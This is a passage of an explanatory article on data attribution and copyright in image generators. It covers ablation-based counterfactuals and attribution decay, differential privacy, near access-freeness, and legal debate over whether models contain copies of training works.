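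Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, avoided the retraining by building each generator from several networks (an ensemble) and switching some of them off. They assign each source, which can be one image or all the images by one artist, to a different combination of half the networks. Four networks give six combinations, enough for six sources. If networks 1 and 2 trained on an artist's pictures, switching them off leaves networks 3 and 4, which didn't train on them. Each of the other five sources is still in the training data of network 3, network 4 or both.

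An ensemble of 22 networks allows 705,432 combinations. At each step of generation, the program averages the noise estimates of the networks that are switched on. Dai and Gifford remove each source in turn, always start from the same noise, and record the largest change to the picture, which they call the counterfactual radius.

They published a larger study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a press release about the research, they trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. For comparison, they trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same data. The two kinds of generator produced images of about the same quality overall, though the ensembles did poorly with little data.

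The counterfactual radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law that Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. With large sets, they could often remove any single image, or every image by any one artist, without changing the output. To check that the ensembles weren't the cause, they trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale and found the same decay. The decay persisted when they removed a constant fraction of the data, so each image's smaller share of a larger set doesn't fully explain it. It also appeared in models with text prompts and class labels, and under four measures of similarity.

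In most cases, "without changing" means without changing noticeably. In the 2024 experiments, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on black-and-white digits divided into 190 groups. Only 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed exactly the same whichever group was removed. Their fitted trend predicted imperceptible changes at 100 million images, but that is about 600 times as many as in the largest set they tested.

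They also found that removing the training image most similar to an output often made little difference when the training set was large. Resemblance alone is therefore weak evidence that an output depends on a particular image.

### From no change to no responsibility

Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, the data didn't affect the output, and it makes little sense to attribute the output to that data. The experiments support this for single sources, but it doesn't follow that the sources bear no responsibility.

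Suppose the training set contains two copies of a photograph and the model reproduces it. Removing just one copy wouldn't change the output, because the other is enough to produce it, so the argument would imply that neither copy was responsible. Philosophers discuss the same problem with firing squads, where removing one soldier wouldn't have saved the prisoner if every shot was fatal.

The duplicates don't have to be exact. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) considers a collection without any of David Hockney's works. Dai called such scenarios speculative, but said that a model could still generate something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of the painting remained in the data, such as parodies or photographs with it in the background. Hockney's painting would then have influenced the output even though removing his own files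 changed nothing.

Small contributions can also add up, just as ballots together decide an election won by 1,000 votes even though no single ballot changes the result. Dai and Gifford acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested removing several sources together. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the effect of removing a whole group, such as an artistic style, by briefly training the finished model further instead of starting again. Such estimates could support payments to a group of artists even if nobody can measure each artist's share.

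Dai told Yavuz that if training on people's work is infringement, then "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Yavuz doubts that a defence based on scale will persuade critics. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* points out that a developer could generate pictures repeatedly, keep only those with a small counterfactual radius, and use them to deny having had access to a particular work. That denial would be false if the developer had copied the work to train on it.

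Attribution decay also doesn't apply to memorised images. Kaptur reports that production models still make near copies at a rate of roughly one in a million. That figure may come from the search of Stable Diffusion. If so, it understates the rate.

### Differential privacy

A developer can also limit the influence of each image during training. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one image and any set W of possible results,

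P(W | D₁) ≤ e^ε × P(W | D₂)

The results can be trained models or anything people make with them. Most practical methods allow a small extra probability δ on the right-hand side. They limit how far each image can move the model's parameters in a training step, then add random noise to the total.

Suppose a model trained without a certain photograph would produce a near copy of it once in 10^12 pictures. With ε = 1, adding the photograph to the training set can make a near copy at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10, the factor is 22,000, which allows about two copies a day from a service that makes 100 million pictures a day. Even this loose guarantee is useful, because high dimension makes the starting probability so small. But a common choice of δ, one in 100,000, would allow another 1,000 copies a day, averaged over possible training runs, so δ has to be far smaller.

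With δ = 0, differential privacy also keeps van den Burg and Williams's memorisation score at or below ε. But a low score on one training set doesn't prove that the method is differentially private, because the definition covers every possible training set.

Duplicates weaken the guarantee. If a photograph appears k times, the factor becomes e^(kε). At ε = 1, that is about 22,000 for ten copies and about 10^43 for 100. The developer has to remove duplicates first or treat all copies of a photograph as one unit. Protecting everything by one photographer requires treating all her pictures as one unit, which takes more noise.

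The noise that differential privacy adds during training lowers image quality. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn et al., 2022) reports an FID (lower is better) of 5.0 on handwritten digits with ε = 10, 23.4 with ε = 1 and 61.9 with ε = 0.2. On CIFAR-10, *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (Ghalebikesabi et al., 2023) reports 9.8 with ε = 10, while good models without privacy reach about 2. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues first trained their model on ImageNet without privacy, so the guarantee doesn't cover the ImageNet pictures. Rare subjects are likely to lose the most quality, because noise hides whatever only a few images show.

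Differential privacy also fits copyright law poorly. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2023) point out that copying isn't always infringement. Differential privacy limits the influence of every training image, so it restricts some uses that the law allows.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) designed a guarantee specifically for copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They compare a model p with a "safe" model that had no access to a protected work C. In the strict version of their definition, p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, prompt x and output y,

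p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

If the safe model would produce a near copy once in a trillion pictures, a guarantee of k = 10 allows about one in a billion.

One way to achieve this is to split the training set so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a network on each half. The generator gives every output the smaller of the two networks' probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. In this invented example, only the first network trained on the photograph:

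| Output | First network | Second network | Smaller value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the photograph | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| New picture A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5999 |
| New picture B | 0.2 | 0.4999 | 0.2 | 0.3999 |

The smaller values add up to 0.5001, so rescaling roughly doubles them, and k is log₂(1/0.5001), or about 1 bit. The chance of a copy falls from 50 percent to 0.02 percent.

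Nobody can list all the outputs of a real image generator, so Vyas and colleagues also propose drawing from an ordinary model and rejecting any picture that is much less probable under either of the two networks than under that model. They reported little loss of quality in their experiments. But the developer has to train extra networks, each on half of the data, and estimate the probability of every picture, which takes many passes through a diffusion model.

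High dimension weakens this guarantee. If the two networks' log-probabilities differ by an average of only 0.01 bits for each of 16,384 latent numbers, they differ by 164 bits for the whole picture. For two bell curves that differ only in their centres, k would then be about 44 bits. The guarantee would allow a probability about 20 trillion times the safe one, so a safe probability of one in 10^12 would offer no protection.

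Splitting the data also fails if both halves contain copies of the same photograph, which is likely if it was widely published. The limit applies to each draw, so a user who draws 10,000 images has 10,000 chances of getting a copy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. It also proves that differential privacy gives stronger copyright protection, provided the developer has first removed duplicates, including works derived from the same original.

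### Whether the model contains a copy

These guarantees limit what comes out of a model, but a court may also have to decide whether the model itself is a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to decide this by how easily people can extract the work from it. Their own evidence and most of their examples concern text. When they gave Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B a short passage from the start of the first *Harry Potter* book, it produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The same procedure didn't reproduce Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained the model on that too. By their test, the model contains a copy of the *Harry Potter* book but not of *Sandman Slim*.

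The difficult case is a work that the model reproduces about once in 1,000 attempts. American law requires a copy to be fixed in a material object for more than a passing moment. Lemley and Cooper argue that the model doesn't store the other 999 outputs in advance but makes them on request, and that the same may be true of the one that matches the work. The model would then store a set of ingredients rather than a finished work.

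Lemley and Cooper acknowledge the counterargument that a memorised passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has one in 100 million, which clearly gives the passage a special status in the model. For comparable books that the models hadn't trained on, the probabilities of matching passages were between 10^−27 and 10^−16. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a work which takes thousands of attempts to extract is memorised in the technical sense but probably not copied in the legal sense. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including one against Stability AI, but had no clients as of July 2026.

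An image generator's output can be rare across random seeds but certain for a particular seed. If a copy appears for one seed in 1,000, anyone who writes down that seed can produce the copy whenever they like.

In 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether a model is or contains a copy of its training data. A court in Munich held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, and that decision is under appeal. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The courts considered different models, evidence and laws, so the rulings don't directly conflict. Lemley and Cooper report that American courts have not yet ruled on the question.

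If a model contains a copy of a training image, everyone who downloads the model also copies the image. A company that publishes its model could therefore owe more than one that keeps the same model on its own servers. Courts could also order a model destroyed, though they might instead find that the copy inside it is fair use or too trivial to matter.

The result of a test based on ease of extraction also depends on the extraction methods available. Lemley and Cooper note that newer methods have found memorised text that older ones missed. A model that contains no copy by this test in 2026 could therefore contain one in 2027, even if its parameters stay the same.
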